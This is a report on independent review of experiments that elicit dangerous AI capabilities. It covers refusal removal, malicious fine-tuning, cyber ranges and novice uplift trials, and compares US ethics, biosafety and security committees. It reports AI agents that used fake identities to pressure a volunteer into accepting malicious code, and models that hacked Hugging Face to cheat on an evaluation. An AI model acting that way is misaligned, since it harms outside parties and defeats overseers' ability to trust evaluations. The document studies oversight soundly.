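# Independent review of experiments that elicit hazardous AI capabilities

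## What these experiments are and whom they can harm

Companies that build large AI models, and outside organisations that test them, run experiments to bring out abilities that could do serious harm. A tester may remove a model's refusals and set it to break into a computer network, or give a model to people with no laboratory experience and measure how far it gets them towards making a virus. Capability elicitation is the general term for deliberately bringing out the most a model can do, whether by prompting, tools, further training or removing safeguards. The aim is to learn about a danger before someone else exploits it. But a successful experiment also produces the dangerous ability, if only inside a test environment, so somebody has to judge beforehand whether that is acceptable.

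### Why testers take the safeguards off

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many tests score a refusal as a wrong answer. A low score can therefore mean either that a model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge but declines to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case, in which the version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI meant to release scored 0.0 on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused them. After further training removed the refusals and improved its biology ability, the model beat the human expert baseline on those questions.

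SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the same gap in a much stronger model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused outright. A helpful-only version, which lacked the training to refuse harmful requests, set a new high score on the task.

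Releasing only a version that refuses hazardous requests does not reliably keep ordinary users from a model's hazardous capabilities. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and a user with modest skill can train the refusals away. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that a developer cannot treat those refusals as a durable safeguard. Refusals offer more protection when a model stays on the company's servers, but the protection is still incomplete. When SecureBio tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems on that test refuse more than 90%.

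Removing a model's refusals still does not reveal everything it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Users had GPT-3 for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step raised its performance considerably. Evaluators therefore always have a reason to try better tools or more training, but every change that makes the measurement more informative also makes the experiment more hazardous.

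### Four kinds of experiment

In the simplest kind of experiment, testers ask a model a set of questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 107 questions on practical laboratory problems. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false one. Beam scored 52%, against 21.1% for human experts. This score measures knowledge and does not establish that the model could help anyone carry out the work. To get closer to the most a model can do, testers use helpful-only models. OpenAI put its biology questions to a helpful-only version of its o3 model to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, specialists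 in virology and molecular biology questioned the helpful-only version by hand. The hazard in these experiments lies in the model's answers, which SecureBio found occasionally included potentially hazardous material, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations, when OpenAI's filters were off.

A more invasive kind of experiment trains the model further in a hazardous skill. Wallace and colleagues, who call theirs malicious fine-tuning, simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used an extra round of reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they trained it with a web browser on specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. The resulting model scored below o3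 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology benchmarks and was worse than human experts at debugging protocols. The team did not fine-tune rival open-weight models in the same way, so its comparison with them probably understates what they could do and makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. Thinking Machines later ran a similar test on its Inkling models and found no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models offer.

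In cyberattack exercises, the model carries out actions instead of just answering questions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent must complete a long sequence of steps without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in 2026. The model also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts; no model had solved that range before. The networks are small and have no active defenders, so these success rates cannot be applied directly to attacks on a well-run company. AISI also expects that scores would rise with a larger computing budget.

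The fourth kind involves people. An uplift study measures how much AI access improves people's performance on a task, compared with a group without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the result as a ratio,

U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of people working with the AI and H that of people with ordinary tools such as a search engine. A ratio of 1 means the AI added nothing, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people without AI cannot do the task at all, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value; Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning of its own, since the AI has given people an ability they did not have. They also recommend a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether the people contribute anything beyond passing its output along.

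The largest laboratory example is a 2025 trial in which 153 novices worked on tasks that model the making of a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in how many finished with and without LLM help. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) traces part of that result to mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

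*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. It can mean any gain in human performance, help to bad actors in particular, or, in OpenAI's occasional usage, the improvement of one model version over another. Studies of this last kind have no human participants. A reviewer who sees the word in a proposal has to ask which kind of study it is.

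### Who bears the harm

Participants are the most visible group. In a laboratory uplift study, they are beginners handling living cells and unfamiliar equipment, and the design deliberately withholds technical guidance because it would distort the measurement. Participants in studies without a laboratory can also be harmed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) mentions emotional distress among crowdworkers. It also mentions a test in which evaluators used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. It is hard to say whether that worker was a participant or a bystander, and different protections apply in each case.

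Laboratory staff and neighbours bear the risk of an accident, such as an exposure at the bench or a failure of containment, the physical or technical barriers that keep an organism or AI system inside its test environment. Much of this risk depends on choices that researchers make before any reviewer sees the plan. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to use safe proxy tasks instead of harmful ones. Hong and colleagues had novices produce a virus carrying a fluorescent marker gene instead of the pathogen a real attacker would want, and Scale AI ran an uplift study entirely digitally, with no biological materials. These precautions make experiments somewhat less realistic. Success at a proxy does not always predict success at the real task, and a digital study cannot show whether a novice could have done the work by hand.

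The owners of outside computer systems have no part in the experiment and usually do not know it is happening. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code. AISI had left the internet connection open to make the test realistic, and found no resulting harm, partly because the volunteer refused. The same month, OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, as The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, summarised in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on an evaluation.

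These experiments can also harm the public if what they produce gets out. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a method for eliciting a dangerous capability. Barriers that protect people in the room do not reduce this risk. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that automated laboratories need separate controls for equipment safety and biosecurity, because an interlock can stop a robot arm but not the release of a harmful protocol.

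Shevlane and colleagues described the problem early, when few such tests existed, and their list of four things that can leak still applies.

- Results can be hazardous on their own, because news that an attack is possible may draw investment into it. Their comparison is the atomic bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s, by one account, was that it could work.
- Evaluation datasets can serve as training material for someone who wants the ability that they test.
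- Elicitation techniques carry over to similar models, and the danger is greater when finding them took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment.
- Trained models are the most direct case. If a team merely applies a standard method to an existing model, it adds little to what others could do. If producing the dangerous ability would count as a research contribution in its own right, Shevlane and colleagues consider the work arguably comparable to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a pathogen new or stronger properties.

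What the second entry describes has already happened. When Wallace and colleagues assembled biology data to make gpt-oss more dangerous, they drew partly on published question sets, including part of LAB-Bench, a benchmark that measures models' biological skills. They worked inside OpenAI and had a defensive purpose, but anyone can download the same question sets.

### Whether to run, to release and to publish

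Running one of these experiments, releasing the model and publishing the result are separate decisions, though discussion often merges them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the malicious fine-tuning tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level of biological or cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework. That finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. When publishing the work, Wallace and colleagues chose to describe their method only in general terms and to withhold the weights of the fine-tuned models. By then a fine-tuned model already existed on OpenAI's computers, so neither the release decision nor the publication decision could settle whether to train a model towards biological and cyber harm.

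The cyber exercise at AISI supports the same conclusion. Its agents ran with filters switched off, in configurations that no customer could buy, so even a careful review of the public product would not have examined them. A cautious release policy can even increase the need to review experiments, because it relies on tests that go as far as an attacker would.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a mature system might require an outside auditor or a regulator to approve a risky training run, but for the evaluations themselves they asked for caution and for safety protocols that the evaluators would write. They also wanted a demanding risk assessment for the most dangerous trained models, but did not say who should carry it out.

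Independent review of elicitation experiments mainly addresses that gap, the decision to run the experiment. Biomedical research already has bodies that make such decisions. An institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call a research ethics committee, approves research on people and protects its participants. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with genetically modified or hazardous biological material and sets the containment it needs. A security reviewer asks whether someone could misuse the methods, data or products of the work. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review entity (IRE) does this for life-science research.

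In two-body review, one body examines the ethics of an experiment and another examines its biosafety or security. If one body misses something or gives way to pressure, the other may still object. This safeguard is weaker if the same pressure reaches both, and AI companies have commercial reasons to want their tests done quickly and their models released. Can the two reviews be independent of the company and of each other when one company employs the researchers and both sets of reviewers?

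## How research institutions divide ethics, biosafety and security review

In the United States, a university that plans a hazardous life-science experiment with volunteers may need approval from three committees: an institutional review board (IRB) for ethics, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) for biosafety and an institutional review entity (IRE) for security. The committees were created under separate rules, written decades apart, and differ in their membership, the questions they ask and what happens when they refuse approval. All three are normally part of the institution that employs the researchers, so universities employed both researchers and their reviewers long before AI companies did. Outside members, conflict-of-interest rules and a federal agency that can withdraw funding partly protect the reviewers' independence.

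### Ethics review stops at the participants

Congress made IRBs a condition of federal health-research grants in the National Research Act of 1974. A later rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 1981) gave IRBs most of the powers they still have. Federal agencies now share one version of these regulations, known as the Common Rule. Williams counted 19 funding agencies under it in *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects*, an analysis for Congress.

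Ethics review is required when a federal agency conducts or supports research on people, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless and painless tasks for consenting adults, such as solving puzzles or playing an online game. A study that gives adults written biology questions, with and without a chatbot, could plausibly qualify if its records meet a privacy condition. The subject of the questions would not matter, because the exemption depends on harm to the person answering.

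HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires an IRB to have at least five members, including one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. A valid meeting needs a majority of the members, including a non-scientist. The unaffiliated member does not have to attend, so an IRB can lawfully approve a study when everyone present has ties to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in its review. A salary from the institution is not in itself a conflict, and the IRB only has to list each member's employment, shareholding or other relationship with the institution.

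To approve a study, the IRB must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits to participants and the importance of the expected knowledge. It also checks informed consent, privacy and the fair selection of participants. The provision that matters most for dangerous knowledge is that an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. The provision's example is the effect of research on public policy.

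The policy example reflects disputes from when HHS wrote the 1981 rule. Critics of its first proposal argued that wider compulsory review would intrude on academic freedom and might violate the First Amendment. The final rule exempted most survey and interview research. HHS also explained that commentators had found the risk-benefit requirement confusing, and that IRBs should weigh the possible effects of conducting a study, not its eventual effects on policy. The drafters were probably trying to stop committees from blocking a study because they disliked where its findings might lead. But the rule's general wording also excludes misuse of the findings from IRB review.

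The exclusion applies only to risks. If a trial might reveal that AI helps novices make a virus, the IRB may treat the importance of that finding as a reason to approve the trial, but it should not treat the possibility that a published result could help an attacker as a reason to reject it. The IRB's criteria therefore give a member who worries about such misuse no basis for voting no.

The IRB rules have a different gap for bystanders. The approval criteria refer to risks to "subjects", while the duty to report unanticipated problems refers to risks to "subjects or others". An IRB would therefore formally consider someone like the volunteer whom AISI's agents pressured in July 2026 mainly after the event, through a report.

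Within its remit, an IRB can refuse a study, require changes, send someone to observe the research, and suspend or end its approval if the researchers break the IRB's conditions or a participant suffers unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials can block research that the IRB has approved, but they cannot approve research that it has rejected. In 1981, HHS left one way around a refusal by letting institutions set up an appeal to another IRB.

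Outsiders see little of an IRB's deliberations. An IRB must keep minutes that record its votes, its reasons for refusals and any controversy, and federal officials may inspect them. The Common Rule does not require the IRB to publish the minutes, and in 1981 HHS intended to limit access to IRB members, HHS officials and investigators looking at their own files.

### Biosafety review sets the containment

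An IBC's authority comes from the guidelines on recombinant and synthetic genetic material that the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH, first issued in 1976. The guidelines are a condition of funding, not a regulation like the Common Rule. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, they apply to all research with this material, including projects funded by others, at any organisation that receives NIH support for such research.

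The type of experiment determines how much review it gets. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), the most sensitive categories need approval from both NIH and the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) before work starts. A large middle group needs only the IBC's prior approval, and for some low-risk work the researcher can notify the committee on the day the experiment begins. The university tells researchers who are unsure of their category to register the work anyway.

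The IBC independently assesses the containment level and examines the facilities, procedures and staff training. If a study gives a biological product to people, the IBC reviews biosafety matters, such as whether participants might shed a virus, and leaves consent to the IRB. The IBC has no duty to decide whether the knowledge is worth the risk. Researchers must have the IBC's approval before they begin or change work that requires it, and the IBC may not authorise an experiment outside the guidelines' categories until NIH has set the containment level.

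Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) give outsiders a slightly larger place than IRBs do. The charter of the committee at UNT Health, a Texas university, states the NIH minimum as five members, two of them unaffiliated people who represent the surrounding community. NIH reviews and approves the membership. Companies that follow the NIH guidelines voluntarily can pay outside members and still count them as unaffiliated, because NIH specifies that employing someone solely to sit on the IBC does not make that person affiliated.

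IBCs also work more publicly. Under its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH publishes the names and roles of the members of all registered committees and expects institutions to post approved minutes, with any permitted redactions, of every meeting held since 1 June 2025.

NIH has proposed replacing the guidelines. The *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, contains a draft policy that would extend IBC review from genetically modified material to laboratory research with biohazards generally, including unmodified pathogens that infect people, toxins and prions. The policy would keep the committees' two outside members and require institutions to post incident reports as well as minutes for at least five years. Institutions would have to report serious incidents, such as a possible laboratory-acquired infection, to NIH within 24 hours, whereas the current guidelines allow 30 days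 for significant accidents.

The draft would loosen review of lower-risk work by letting one IBC member or a small subgroup approve experiments with well-characterised cell lines or ordinary pathogens of moderate risk, then report to the full committee. One person might therefore be the only one to review the biosafety of a trial that teaches novices cell culture before it is approved. The draft also gives IBCs a small role in security by requiring that their members be able to choose biosecurity measures "when appropriate". It mentions AI only in its definition of novel organisms, which may be the product of synthetic biology combined with AI. If a novel organism has no recognised containment level, the IBC would have to wait for NIH to set one.

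Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026. Its requirements would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the existing guidelines would stay in force into 2027.

### Security review was rewritten twice in two years

The institutional review entity (IRE) has the least settled remit of the three. The federal government built security review through separate policies in 2012, 2014 and 2017, after scientists and officials became concerned about dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also be used to cause serious harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these policies and divided the research it covered into two categories. The first covered experiments that involved listed agents or toxins and had specified worrying outcomes. The second covered research that might reasonably produce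 or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential.

That policy placed computer models outside its scope and offered voluntary guidance on them, which an institution could ignore without breaking the conditions of its grants. Still, the guidance was an early acknowledgement that software might belong in biosecurity review.

The 2024 policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. That same month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for an end to dangerous gain-of-function research, suspended federal funding for work that might qualify, and ordered a new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices that followed, including one from June 2025 on terminating or suspending such projects. Universities that had spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy had to stop and wait for the new one.

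The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was issued in July 2026 and replaces the list of agents with a definition based on outcomes. Research is dangerous gain-of-function if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results with a biological agent, and could have significant negative consequences for society. The seven results include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, helping it evade detection, and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund such research. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of these results, but only after a new national body has reviewed it.

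The policy includes information hazards among the possible negative consequences, so security reviewers must consider a type of risk that the Common Rule excludes from IRB review.

The IRE does this work at the institution. It must have at least five members with enough life-science expertise to review the research, and none may have a conflict of interest with the project. The policy encourages institutions to add local residents and IBC members but does not require any outsiders. At UCLA, the standing members include the biosafety officer and the official who handles gain-of-function questions for the university, and the research office provides the staff. The committee can also review projects by email. Sharing a biosafety officer helps the IRE and the IBC notice the same problem, but a problem that officer overlooks can also get past both reviews.

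The IRE writes the risk-benefit analysis "in conjunction with" the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. They later write the full assessment and the risk-reduction plan together, and the IRE's findings then go to the funding agency. Under the policy, the IRE must check the plan every year and keep records, but it does not have to publish its decisions. The policy also does not expressly allow it to end an experiment, so its written power to stop work is weaker than an IRB's.

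More of the independence comes from a higher level of review, by what the policy calls an independent third-party review body. Federal agencies were to create a single body within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. Its members are to include officials and specialists in fields such as microbiology, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement, and it must name them and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It normally has 90 days to make a recommendation, reports publicly each year, and may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared their work not dangerous. The body is independent of the university and the scientist, but less clearly independent of the funders, who establish it, receive its advice and make the final decision.

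The policy counts an outcome as "potential" if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Two competent committees could easily disagree about which outcomes qualify. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends that agencies adopt a transparent framework with defined criteria, which human experts or AI reviewers could apply. Defined criteria would make decisions easier to compare and less susceptible to pressure, but researchers could also learn to design experiments that avoid meeting them.

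The policy's brief provisions on AI do not prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make or modify a dangerous agent based on such a design. SecureBio's test, in which a helpful-only model designed sequences to evade DNA screening, would therefore have fallen outside the funding ban even with federal funding, as long as nobody proposed to build the sequences. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* drew attention to an interagency group that will monitor developments where biology meets AI. The policy gives that group no power to approve or stop anything.

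### One protocol before three committees

Suppose a US university seeks a federal grant for a trial in which novices, half of them using a helpful-only model, alter a weakened laboratory virus so that it infects a new type of cell. The novices are research participants, the virus is genetically modified, and a change in the tissue it infects is one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy.

Security review comes first, starting before the application is submitted. The principal investigator must decide whether the work might be dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to that decision in writing. If it might be, the investigator and the IRE complete an initial analysis, and a designated official certifies the application. At UCLA, the university's own screening can also send a project to the IRE, and this catches some cases that an investigator has missed or played down.

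If the agency is interested, the investigator and the IRE prepare the full assessment and the risk plan, and the national body reviews them. The plan has to change the experiment so that it cannot become dangerous gain-of-function research. Promising to carry out the dangerous version carefully is not enough. In this trial, the team might switch to a virus that cannot replicate.

The IBC and the IRB can conduct their reviews at the same time, possibly months after the IRE. Neither has to wait for the other's decision. In 1981, HHS decided that an application without definite plans for human participants could receive a grant before any IRB had seen it, provided that the IRB approved the research before anyone took part. The IRB may therefore be the last to learn of an experiment, after everyone else already considers it settled.

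The IRB would see the novices as participants whose consent and safety need protection, while the IBC would see them as untrained people handling a modified virus. The guidelines require training for laboratory staff, which conflicts with the trial's purpose of withholding technical help. If the IBC insists on more instruction, the investigator has to take the altered protocol back to the IRB, and also to the IRE if the change raises the gain-of-function risk. No federal rule requires the IRB to send a troubling protocol to the IRE. Most referrals pass through the investigator, who has the most to gain from a quick approval.

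No joint body settles disagreements between the committees. A refusal by the IRB stops a federally funded trial even if the IBC accepts the containment and the national body has no objection, and a refusal by the IBC stops the laboratory work regardless of the IRB's view of the consent form. Approval by one committee never makes up for refusal by another, which is the main protection that separate review offers. The weakness is that each committee can approve its own part while nobody judges the whole, so a trial with a moderate risk on every count could pass all three. The IRB weighs knowledge against harm to participants, the IBC checks containment without weighing benefits, and the IRE weighs benefits against harm to society.

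If the national body recommends against an experiment on security grounds, the agency withholds its money, but the experiment does not become illegal. The university could look for a private sponsor, though it would still have to report the work to its main federal funder each year. The policy also "strongly encourages" the university to have procedures for preventing dangerous research, and notes that stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

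Responsibility for reporting unexpected results is divided in a similar way. If the virus unexpectedly becomes more dangerous, the investigator must stop the experiment immediately and notify the IRE, the university's designated official and the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule does not require notifying the IRB, which would learn of the problem through its own reporting rules. An institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

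In late 2026 the trial would probably not have reached that stage. The executive order's suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and the new review bodies exist. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up IREs under the new policy, and UCLA still describes its procedures as interim.

### Where federal money runs out

Nearly every duty described so far depends on federal money, although the rules differ on which money counts.

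| Duty | What brings it into force | A company without that money |
|---|---|---|
| IRB review under the Common Rule | Federal conduct or support of the particular study | No duty under this rule |
| IBC review under the current guidelines | NIH support for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid work anywhere in the organisation | Encouraged to comply |
| IBC review under NIH's draft | Any NIH funding at the institution | Encouraged to comply |
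| Security screening and IRE review under the 2026 policy | Federal life-science funding at the institution | "Strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent procedures |

The Common Rule's narrow reach was deliberate. A national commission had recommended that IRBs review all human research at an institution, and HHS at first proposed to cover every non-exempt study at institutions that took its research money. Most of the nearly 100 commentators who addressed the point objected. Supporters argued that participants deserve the same protection whoever funds the research. HHS narrowed the proposal after its lawyers found no clear mandate in the 1974 Act for anything beyond research funded by the Public Health Service. Even the broader proposal would not have reached a company that took no HHS money.

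Separate Food and Drug Administration rules require IRB review for clinical studies of drugs and medical devices, including studies that companies fund themselves. These rules do not normally cover an experiment that measures whether a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory.

An AI company that pays for its own uplift study and runs it in its own building may therefore have no federal duty to consult any of the three committees. If the company works with a federally funded university, the IBC must review covered laboratory work done at the university, whoever pays for it, and the university must screen the project for gain-of-function concerns. The Common Rule would still not apply to a study the company funds entirely, unless the university had chosen to extend the rule to all its research.

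The 2026 policy puts some pressure on institutions without federal funding. Carrying out the research it describes without equivalent oversight may affect their eligibility for future federal funding and contracts. This could matter to a technology company that sells to the government, but the warning concerns work with biological agents, so a company that only tests a model would have little reason to heed it.

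In Great Britain, biosafety duties depend on the activity, not on who funds it. The 2014 regulations on the contained use of genetically modified organisms require companies and universities alike to assess the risk, take advice from a genetic modification safety committee and notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace-safety regulator. The most hazardous classes of work cannot begin without official consent, so the final power to stop it lies outside the institution. Ethics and misuse are less tightly regulated. Universities run their own ethics committees for much research outside the health service, and major research funders ask applicants to consider misuse, but no statute requires a counterpart to the IRE. The contained-use regulations apply only when there is an organism to contain, so they do not cover experiments that take place only on a computer, which are also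 outside the remit of an American IBC.

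## How review was divided in laboratory trials of AI assistance

The 2025 trial in which 153 novices worked on the steps of making a virus took place at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An IRB, a biosafety committee and an advisory board were all involved, but the published account describes some of them in much more detail than others.

### The Active Site trial

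Hong and colleagues recruited 153 volunteers, about four-fifths of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The volunteers came to the laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen conversations for dangerous content.

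The volunteers worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks model reverse genetics, in which a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence. Staff gave the volunteers goals but no protocols, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant reagents.

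Four of the 77 volunteers with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Success was much rarer than the 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively, that the team had planned for, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In cell culture, the group with models did better, at 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated the effect on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models of mid-2025 were useless to novices, though it is better evidence that they did not transform what novices could do.

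### Who reviewed what

| Body | Members | Role that Hong and colleagues record |
|---|---|---|
| Advarra, a commercial IRB | Not named | Approved the protocol and all amendments |
| Institutional biosafety committee (IBC) | Two people named | Helped with "study design and operations" |
| Advisory board | Ten people named, including one from each of two funders | Advised on design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing, authorised publication |

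Advarra's role is the clearest. The trial raised many issues that ethics boards ordinarily review. Volunteers earned an hourly wage and a completion bonus, software tracked their internet and model use, and the consent materials had to make clear that they could leave without losing pay for time already spent.

Approval of amendments also mattered. By the second day, so few volunteers had passed the pipetting test that Hong and colleagues introduced an easier standard for moving on. Anyone who missed even that standard by day 10 could still go on to cell culture and cloning. Advarra approved the change as part of the protocol. The biosafety committee would more naturally decide whether people who cannot yet measure liquids accurately should handle human cells, but Hong and colleagues do not record whether it considered the question.

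The IBC appears only in the acknowledgements, where Hong and colleagues thank two of its members, Evan Fields and Jeff Kaufman, in the same sentence as a long list of advisers and helpers. The paper does not describe what the committee examined, what conditions it set or whether it could have stopped the work. The committee may well have done everything a biosafety committee normally does. If Fields and Kaufman were its only members, it was smaller than the five-member minimum in the NIH guidelines. Those guidelines may not have applied to the trial, since the grants listed in the paper came from private funders.

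The advisory board, made up of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, came closest to doing the job of an institutional review entity at a university. It was the only body with a recorded duty to consider how the results might be misused, which an IRB is supposed to leave aside under the federal rules. The board only advised on the design, and its one recorded decision, whether to publish, came after the volunteers had spent eight weeks in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues name nobody with the power to stop the trial on security grounds before it started.

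### Funders, developers and reviewers

The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up to work on safety, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risk. Each had one representative on the advisory board. A third funder, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, had no seat. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on aspects of the study design but had no authority over design or implementation.

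That assurance does not cover publication, which the board authorised. Two of the board's ten members represented funders, and Hong and colleagues do not say how the board reached its decision or whether those two stood aside. The finding was mildly reassuring for the companies, so the board's approval is little evidence of how it would have treated an alarming one. An alarming finding would have been both more dangerous to publish and more awkward for the companies. If the board had withheld it, an outsider could not have told which was the reason.

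Fifteen employees of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) also helped directly with study design and operations, according to the acknowledgements. The first three companies made the models under test. Some cooperation was probably unavoidable, since an outside group cannot easily switch off a developer's safety classifiers by itself. But companies with a stake in the result helped to shape the experiment, helped to pay for it through the Forum and had a voice on the board that released it.

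Hong and colleagues give no affiliations for the two IBC members, but both names match people affiliated with SecureBio, which also tests models for OpenAI. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Evan Fields as a senior research scientist at SecureBio Detection, which looks for signs of new pathogens in genetic sequencing data. Fields has a doctorate in operations research and works on computational methods. The profile is too short to show what biosafety training Fields has, but the speciality it describes is different from the safe handling of cultured cells.

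The evidence for Kaufman is less direct. SecureBio's blog has posts by both IBC members from April 2025, two months before the trial began, including one by Kaufman titled "Scaling Our Pilot Early-Warning System". The posts came from the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that SecureBio has since renamed SecureBio Detection. Both members therefore very likely worked for SecureBio.

Neither biosafety reviewer appears to have worked for Active Site, so the committee had more distance from the researchers' employer than many university committees have. But Hong and colleagues also thank four other people at SecureBio for helping with design and operations, so the reviewers were probably coworkers of people who had worked on the trial. One of the four, Jasper Götting, also sat on the three-person committee that decided which volunteers had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis.

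The authors declare no competing interests. Such a declaration covers only authors, so it can be accurate without disclosing the connections of the people who reviewed the work.

Hong and colleagues protected the trial's result from bias far more visibly than they protected its safety reviews. They registered the main outcome in advance and fixed the analysis plan before anyone learned which volunteers had used AI. An independent statistician ran the random draw using a public source of random numbers, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The paper describes no comparable protection for the safety reviews, such as a rule on when a reviewer must stand aside.

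### Harmless materials and steps that do not join up

Much of the trial's safety came from its materials. The human cells came from a standard laboratory line that had tested negative for human pathogens. The bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, the virus does not cause disease, and the RNA in the last task encoded a human hormone and was unrelated to the virus. Hong and colleagues also made the tasks "chemically and biologically discontinuous", so that completing all of them would not amount to a dangerous procedure. For example, staff supplied the plasmids for the virus task instead of having volunteers use the ones they had built in the cloning task.

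Even a volunteer who ignored every rule would have had no pathogen to work with. Unlike committee review, this safeguard does not depend on anyone being independent or attentive.

Using harmless substitutes makes a trial less realistic. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, that the cloning task was simpler than real cloning, and that nobody had to join the steps into a single project. Success in the trial therefore does not show that a novice could carry out the whole procedure alone. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) likewise note that harmless substitutes may simulate the real threat imperfectly. The missing steps made the trial easier than a real attempt, but volunteers had only eight weeks and could not ask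 other people for help, limits that a real attacker might not face.

Using harmless materials also doesn't limit what the volunteers learn. A substitute task is a useful measurement only if it requires skills similar to those for the dangerous task, so a volunteer who succeeds at a good substitute has learned something transferable. About 95 of the 153 volunteers met the standard for cell culture, which required keeping human cells alive and growing through three rounds of transfer. Thousands of students learn cell culture every year, so the added risk is surely small, but it would grow if later trials used better models and harder tasks.

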